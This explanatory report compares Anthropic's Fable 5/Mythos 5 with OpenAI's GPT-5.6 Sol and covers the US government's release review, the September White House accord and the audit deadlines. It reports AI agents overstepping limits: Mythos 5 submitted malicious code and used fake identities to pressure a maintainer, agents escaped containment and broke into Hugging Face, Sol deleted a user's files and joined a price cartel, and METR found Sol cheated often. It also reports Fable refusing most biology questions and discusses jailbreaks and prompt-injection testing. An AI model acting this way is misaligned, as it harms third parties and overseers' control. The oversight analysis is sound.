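Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* describes them as the same model, except that only Fable has safety classifiers. When the classifiers flagged a request, such as one about hacking, a weaker Claude model answered instead. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

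For most purposes, the fair comparison is between Sol and Fable, because the public could buy both and both had safeguards. Mythos 5 is a better match for Sol in tests of hacking ability, because OpenAI ran those tests with Sol's safeguards reduced. A score for Fable may include answers from the weaker model, so it measures the product Anthropic sold and can understate the underlying model's ability.

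### General ability

Anthropic's Fable scored 59.9 on the Intelligence Index, one point above Sol's 58.9, with both models at max effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) notes that the firm had helped OpenAI evaluate GPT-5.6 before its release, but Fable still ranked first.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Fable scored 162.5 and Sol 161.1. The 90% confidence intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable and 158.7 to 164.4 for Sol, mostly overlap. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 1.4-point gap, if real, amounts to about five weeks of progress.

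Fable's lead on the Intelligence Index came mainly from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Fable scored 40 and Sol 22, out of a maximum of 100. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Mowshowitz described an informal test with a similar result. When asked to read "handwriting" that was random scribbles, Fable said it couldn't, while Sol made up an answer.

### Coding, long tasks and office work

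These are the results for particular kinds of work:

| Test | Sol | Fable 5 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index v1.1 | 80.0 | 77.2 | Both at max effort; Sol in Codex, Fable in Claude Code |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 64.6% | 80% | From OpenAI's launch post, effort not stated |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 52.7% | 40.5% | From OpenAI's launch post, Fable's effort not stated |
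| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | 1,748 | 1,760 | From OpenAI's launch post, effort not stated |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 42% | 56% | Both at max effort; share of marking criteria met |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 94.6% | 92.6% | From OpenAI's launch post, effort not stated |

The Coding Agent Index tests each model in its own company's coding tool, so some of Sol's lead may come from Codex rather than the model. Even so, Artificial Analysis found Sol came first or tied for first on all three tests in the index.

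SWE-Bench Pro gives the opposite result, with Fable ahead by a much larger margin. The day before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Willison suggested that Fable's lead might explain the timing. The criticism may be correct, but both models faced the same flawed tasks, so it doesn't explain why Fable did so much better. Willison, who had early access to Sol, said it did not strike him as better than Fable at complex coding.

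A small test by the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026), who ran each task only three times, also favoured Fable, by 90% to 84%. Fable failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security test, a weakness that had little to do with coding skill. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report.

Sol's biggest lead in the table, 12 points on Agents' Last Exam, is hard to interpret. OpenAI labelled Fable's result "adaptive reasoning", but that feature is always on in Fable, so the label doesn't show which of Fable's five effort levels OpenAI used. The Aggregate Digest reported that Sol took first place on the test's public leaderboard with 30.6%. The previous leader was Claude Opus 4.8, a cheaper Anthropic model, at 27.0%. Either Fable was not on the leaderboard, or it did worse than a model it usually beat. Sol was probably better at these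 tasks, but the 12-point lead may exaggerate the difference.

Other leaderboards had similar problems. Sol beat Fable by 71% to 60% on Opus Magnum Bench, which is based on a puzzle game about building machines, but Sol's entry used a higher effort setting. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Sol came second, ahead of Fable. Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than both, came first, so success in this test depends on more than general ability.

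In office work, Fable's 12-point Elo lead on GDPval-AA is tiny, equivalent to winning about 52% of direct comparisons. The difference is clearer on AA-Briefcase. Sol's slides and spreadsheets looked better than any other model's, but Fable met more of the marking criteria and scored 172 Elo points higher for the quality of its analysis, which means judges would prefer its analysis about 73% of the time.

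### Science and hacking

The two-point difference on GPQA Diamond is too small to matter much. In biology, Fable's safeguards affected the comparison more than its knowledge did. OpenAI left Fable out of GeneBench Pro, a test of genetics and quantitative biology, because Fable refused most of the questions. A biologist could so get more help from Sol, whether or not Sol was better at biology. On HealthBench Professional the two scored about the same, though Mowshowitz read OpenAI's chart as showing a slightly higher best score for Fable.

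Sol also had a major success in mathematics. The day after the public release, OpenAI announced that Sol in ultra mode had proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a problem about 50 years old. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Sol found the proof in under an hour with 64 subagents, and OpenAI published a computer-checkable version. Without a comparable attempt by Fable, the result doesn't show which model was better at mathematics.

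Mythos 5 was probably better than Sol at building exploits. On ExploitBench, with five attempts at each flaw, OpenAI reported 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 73.5% for Sol. These figures are more credible because OpenAI was reporting a competitor's lead, but they come from only one benchmark.

Sol could still be the more useful model for an ordinary developer doing security work, because the public could not use Mythos 5 and Fable's classifiers intervened often. One user told Mowshowitz that Sol let him work on legitimate security projects without "screaming and running away".

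### The cost of a finished task

Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Sol cost half as much for input and 60% as much for output.

The cost gap was wider per task than per token. At max effort, Sol averaged $1.04 per task on the Intelligence Index, 38% of Fable's $2.75. Sol's tokens were cheaper, and it probably used fewer of them. These averages include failed attempts, but the two models' scores were so close that the cost per successful task would give nearly the same ratio. OpenAI's own estimate for Sol was higher, at roughly half of Fable's cost.

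Artificial Analysis put the saving on coding at about 40% per task. The saving might not hold on AA-Briefcase, where Sol met only three-quarters as many of the criteria as Fable. Someone would have to fix what Sol missed, and their time could easily cost more than the tokens.

Poor settings could also eliminate the saving. One user complained that Codex kept starting copies of Sol at high effort for simple jobs, which made it more expensive than Fable. But Mowshowitz found that Sol at low effort was the best value on the Intelligence Index by a wide margin.

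### What experienced users preferred

Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions in the days after the release. He concluded that Fable was smarter and better at planning, while Sol was the "workhorse" for tasks where it was already clear what to do. He considered Fable the best model overall but recommended using both.

Users who preferred Sol often mentioned its persistence. One found it significantly better than Fable at searches that took an hour or two. Another said it caught bugs that Fable buried or missed. Others liked its price, or that they could rely on having access to it. Anthropic had planned to include Fable in its subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge for it separately until the company had more computing capacity.

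Those who preferred Fable said it understood what they were trying to achieve, while Sol took instructions literally. One user had Sol write code from a plan by Fable. Sol followed the plan closely but didn't adapt the existing code to serve the plan's purpose. David Manheim complained that Sol kept stopping and needed repeated prompts to continue.

Reports of Sol's persistence are hard to reconcile with Manheim's experience. The tool, the instructions and the effort setting could all have affected the results, and OpenAI was changing some of these at the time. For the first few days, Sol reasoned one level above the setting users had chosen. The people who replied to Mowshowitz were also mostly enthusiasts, not a representative sample.

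Many of them had Fable plan the work and Sol carry it out, or had Sol review Fable's code. This makes sense if the models tend to make different mistakes. One user said Sol caught a lot of mistakes in Fable's work, but thought Fable would also catch a lot in Sol's.

### Which model behaved better?

Fable seems to have been the safer choice for everyday work, but Mythos 5 behaved worse than Sol in a UK AISI test. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes hacking tests that the institute ran between 25 and 28 July with the models' safety filters off. Ten of the 122 runs included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

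Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm and then searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

The count is strong evidence that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but weaker evidence about how much worse it was than Sol. Comparing their rates would require the number of runs for each model, and a single run could include several of the actions. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, pointed out that neither company sold its model in the form the institute tested. The incident is still relevant to Fable, which is Mythos 5 with classifiers. The classifiers would probably have stopped some of these actions, but they wouldn't remove the underlying tendency.

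The test also differed from the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, whereas UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. He thought the failure in both cases was a lack of monitoring.

In ordinary use, the complaints were mostly about Sol. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that it had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac, which was why he trusted Fable "1000x more". Mowshowitz also thought Fable was less likely to do something disastrous. METR's finding that Sol cheated unusually often is consistent with their views, although METR was not comparing Sol specifically with Fable.

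Sol did better at dealing honestly with suppliers and customers. Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, found that GPT-5.6 never lied to them, whereas recent Claude models had. But Sol made false accusations against its competitors, and in one run it agreed to join an illegal price cartel with Terra, which then reported Sol and asked for it to be disqualified.

### How the companies released them

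Anthropic decided on its own to split access between two versions of its model. In April it had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release of such a model. Less than three months later it released Fable, with classifiers that limited help with hacking and sensitive biology (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). It kept Mythos 5, the version without those classifiers, restricted. OpenAI restricted Sol for only 13 days, at the government's request.

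Anthropic's caution did not prevent government intervention. The export order of 12 June took both models offline, and customers got Fable back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* wrote that the GPT-5.6 intervention "mirrored" this order. Both interventions concerned national security, but Anthropic received a legal order after its release, while OpenAI received a request before releasing GPT-5.6.

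Mowshowitz noticed that the government treated the two companies inconsistently. It forced Fable offline over a narrow jailbreak but let OpenAI sell Sol even though UK AISI had repeatedly found universal ones. Fable's 4.5-point lead on ExploitBench could be cited as evidence that it was more dangerous for hacking, but it is a weak reason for such different treatment. Officials may also have learned from the first case that a shutdown was excessive.

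Anthropic's approach gave it more lasting control over who could use the model without classifiers, but it also meant that people with legitimate biology and security questions got refusals. OpenAI's approach made Sol more useful to these people, but skilled testers could still jailbreak the model it released to the public.

### How the ranking changed after July

The close contest between Sol and Fable 5 lasted only about two weeks before the next major release:

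- **24 July:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI scored it at 161.6, about half a point above Sol.
- **1 September:** Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). On a later version of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Sol 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported Epoch AI scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Fable 5.1 still led in software engineering.
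- **1 November:** Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%, when the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance.
- **9 November:** Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than Fable 5 but more than Sol.
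- **26 November:** GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Safety classifiers lowered the scores of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on GDPx. Kan and colleagues judged Astra weak at software engineering despite its overall lead. Epoch AI also tested both models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

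## Did the review work, and did it set a precedent?

The review probably made GPT-5.6 somewhat harder to misuse at its public release. OpenAI had 13 more days to repair its safeguards while only about 20 partners were using the models. But no published evidence links any particular repair to US officials. The government later turned its June request into a standing arrangement and kept the text secret, so outsiders can't tell which later models were reviewed under it.

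### What changed between 26 June and 9 July

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the public release. The table compares their opening summaries and two of the test results that appear in both.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings | High in cybersecurity and biology, below High in self-improvement | The same |
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | More than 700,000 GPU-hours | The same |
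| Sol's resistance to hidden instructions in search and function results | 0.910 | The same |
| Sol on HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | The same |
| Going beyond the user's intent | More than GPT-5.5, at a low absolute rate | The same |
| Strength of Sol's cyber safeguards | No figure | Block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards |
| Blocked requests | No remedy mentioned | Users can retry on a less capable model |
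| US government | Requested the limited preview | Not mentioned |

The matching scores suggest that OpenAI did not retrain the models during the preview, though it may have reused the earlier results without repeating the tests. The visible changes are in the safeguards around the models and in how the company described them.

In the final card, OpenAI added that it was taking "a more conservative approach" while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt their methods. The tenfold figure doesn't measure what the review achieved in the 13 days, because OpenAI was comparing Sol's safeguards with those of earlier models, not with the ones Sol had on 26 June. The retry option may simply have been preparation for ordinary users, since the partners did not have GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT.

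OpenAI had also hoped to use the preview to reduce needless refusals. On 9 July it was still promising to do so.

The final card has one later addition, dated 3 August. It describes tests with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to discover new attacks and that is particularly good at prompt injection. In some tests a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, and in others an attack through an outside tool was meant to divert GPT-5.6 from the user's request. The public had been using GPT-5.6 for more than three weeks by then, so these results were not part of the case for releasing it.

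### How much of this was the government's doing?

OpenAI had already planned most of the work. In the preview card, it promised to keep testing during the preview, reproduce and fix jailbreaks as people reported them, run automated attacks continuously after launch, and publish an updated card. It said its testing so far had been more intensive than for any earlier release.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The request delayed it, and OpenAI used the time to fix some of the jailbreaks that UK AISI and the private testers had found. Without the delay, the public would probably have been using the models while the company was still making those fixes.

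CAISI's contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI called its talks with officials a "collaborative back and forth", according to Stan, but did not list the changes that came out of them. CAISI may have found a serious weakness that OpenAI then fixed. The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the lack of public findings is only weak evidence that it found nothing.

The review apparently did little about a fault OpenAI had already disclosed. Both cards contain the same warning that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user hadn't asked for, and developers reported deleted files within days of the public release. The officials said they were worried about hacking, so they may never have examined this problem.

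### Was the delay worth it?

A delay can also give defenders time to prepare. The June order gives this as the reason for granting trusted partners early access, which they are supposed to use to strengthen critical infrastructure. Willison had accepted a similar argument for restricting Mythos Preview in April.

For GPT-5.6, the argument is weak. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, while OpenAI's partners had less than two. In that time, a defender would have had to find a flaw, write a fix and get it to users. The last step alone took four days in the sandbox case that Irregular described. OpenAI also kept its partners' names private, so it is unclear how many of them maintain software that the public depends on.

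The benefit was therefore mostly extra time to repair safeguards. Legitimate users also lost fairly little, because the delay lasted 13 days. OpenAI complained in June that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders. That complaint would be stronger if every release had to wait for months.

Secrecy is the more serious objection. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework that his officials had drawn up under the June order. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list, which also included groups that seldom agree on regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that early access could give officials the power to "deny or restrict access for the general public", and that the public should know the standards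 officials apply. It adds that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules, but it does not oppose government review itself.

The usual argument against publishing the tests is that it would help attackers, or help developers train their models to pass. According to the letter, the government may have good reason to withhold some parts. But these concerns are a weaker reason to keep the procedure secret, because the government could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object without revealing any test questions.

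The officials' approval of customers gives some support to critics such as Dean Ball, who called the arrangement licensing under another name. The approval is also hard to reconcile with the White House's position that companies alone decide on releases. Officials could argue that they know which power companies or hospitals most need early access, though nobody has shown that they used such knowledge here.

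Another concern is that delays help foreign competitors. Trump himself presents AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But a 13-day delay matters little in that race. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind in hacking, so the delay used up at most about a tenth of that lead. The actual loss was smaller, because OpenAI could continue its research while customers waited.

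The coalition worried instead about smaller American developers. It argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their position and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it. Some evidence supports the first part of this concern. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August.

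Political favour would be harder to detect. As Mowshowitz noted, officials treated Fable 5 more harshly than Sol, and Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the government that year. There are innocent explanations, and nobody has produced evidence that favouritism decided either case. But without published criteria, officials can't easily show that they applied the same standard to both companies.

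### What a release review could not catch

The most serious known harm involving Sol that summer came from OpenAI's own hacking tests. On 26 June, the day the preview opened, AI agents in one of these tests took control of an internal server. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, the day Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had clearance, and agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

A stricter review of GPT-5.6 would probably not have prevented the intrusion. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so there was no release for the government to review. The agents that did run on Sol had none of the classifiers that OpenAI put in front of the public version, so CAISI's approval of those classifiers would have made no difference.

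That doesn't make the release review a failure, just as an accident at a car factory doesn't make crash tests useless. But it does show that release is a poor time to start oversight if the aim is to prevent harm from frontier models in general. The White House framework only partly addresses this problem. Under the June order, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, but the government's 30 days of access come just before trusted partners receive the model. By then the developer may have been running thousands of copies for months.

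An inspector would have needed different information to see the danger in July, such as how OpenAI isolated its tests, who read the agents' reasoning, and what staff did after an alert. No account of the government's review suggests that officials asked about these things.

### Which later models did the government review?

The framework that officials finished in early August keeps the June order's 30-day limit on testing. According to Goryachev, it also sets requirements for cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and the capability level at which a model counts as covered is classified.

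There is no public confirmation that any of the following models went through this process:

- **GPT-5.6-Cyber**, which OpenAI released to vetted defenders on 10 August. It was much more willing than Sol to help with attacks, so it is the kind of model the order was written for, but in OpenAI's account the vetting was the company's own.
- **Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2**, and the matching Mythos models, which Anthropic released in September and November. Anthropic was at the August meeting, so it at least knew the terms.
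- **GPT-6 Astra**, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

Astra's launch looked most like GPT-5.6's. OpenAI released the model first to selected cybersecurity and business customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models and close to artificial general intelligence, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. The launch came exactly 30 days after the second day of the White House meeting, which left just enough time for a full government test, though the timing could easily be a coincidence.

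A company could have completed the 30 days without anyone outside knowing. The public first heard about the GPT-5.6 request from a news report on Altman's memo, not from an official notice. If the process went quiet, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was working well or had lapsed.

### Why OpenAI held Astra back

OpenAI delayed two versions of Astra, for different reasons. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described this as a pause triggered by OpenAI's safety protocols. The model came out about four weeks later.

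The second delay concerned the conduct of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model yet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had also blamed persistence for much of Sol's overstepping, but released Sol anyway.

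A week before that announcement, the company had paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. Altman told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant "not training a model".

OpenAI publicly gave its own reasons for both delays, and neither company statements nor press reports attribute the delays to a government request. OpenAI also had outside reasons to be careful, since state attorneys general and senators were asking about Hugging Face and OpenAI's president was due at the White House the day after the company announced the second delay. Still, by September the company was holding models back because of how they behaved, which the review of GPT-5.6 had largely not addressed.

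### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. The other companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The accord has four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls and have an independent outside auditor assess whether they were effective. Each company would also have a board committee to examine the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law, although Trump had promised earlier that day that the government would not limit AI development.

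Reactions to the accord were mixed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps.

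*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. This is close to what the coalition had feared three weeks earlier, that a large company would write the rules for itself and its competitors. But Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting and did not sign, which suggests that companies could refuse.

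The administration also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)). Its report is therefore due around the end of January 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed what each company had agreed to do:

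| Due by | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

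These controls come closer to addressing the Hugging Face problem than the review of GPT-5.6 did. They are meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the companies apply them to research models as well as products, an auditor could examine tests like the ones that went wrong in July.

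The timetable has weak points. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to check the company against. The companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the commitment on board committees is only an aim.

### What is voluntary?

These arrangements are all voluntary. A developer can decline to submit a model under the August framework. The accord and its deadlines are pledges, so the government cannot fine a company simply for hiring its auditor late.

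A company thinking about breaking a pledge still has to consider that the government can restrict exports and choose which companies it buys from. OpenAI had to consider the same powers when officials asked it to delay GPT-5.6.
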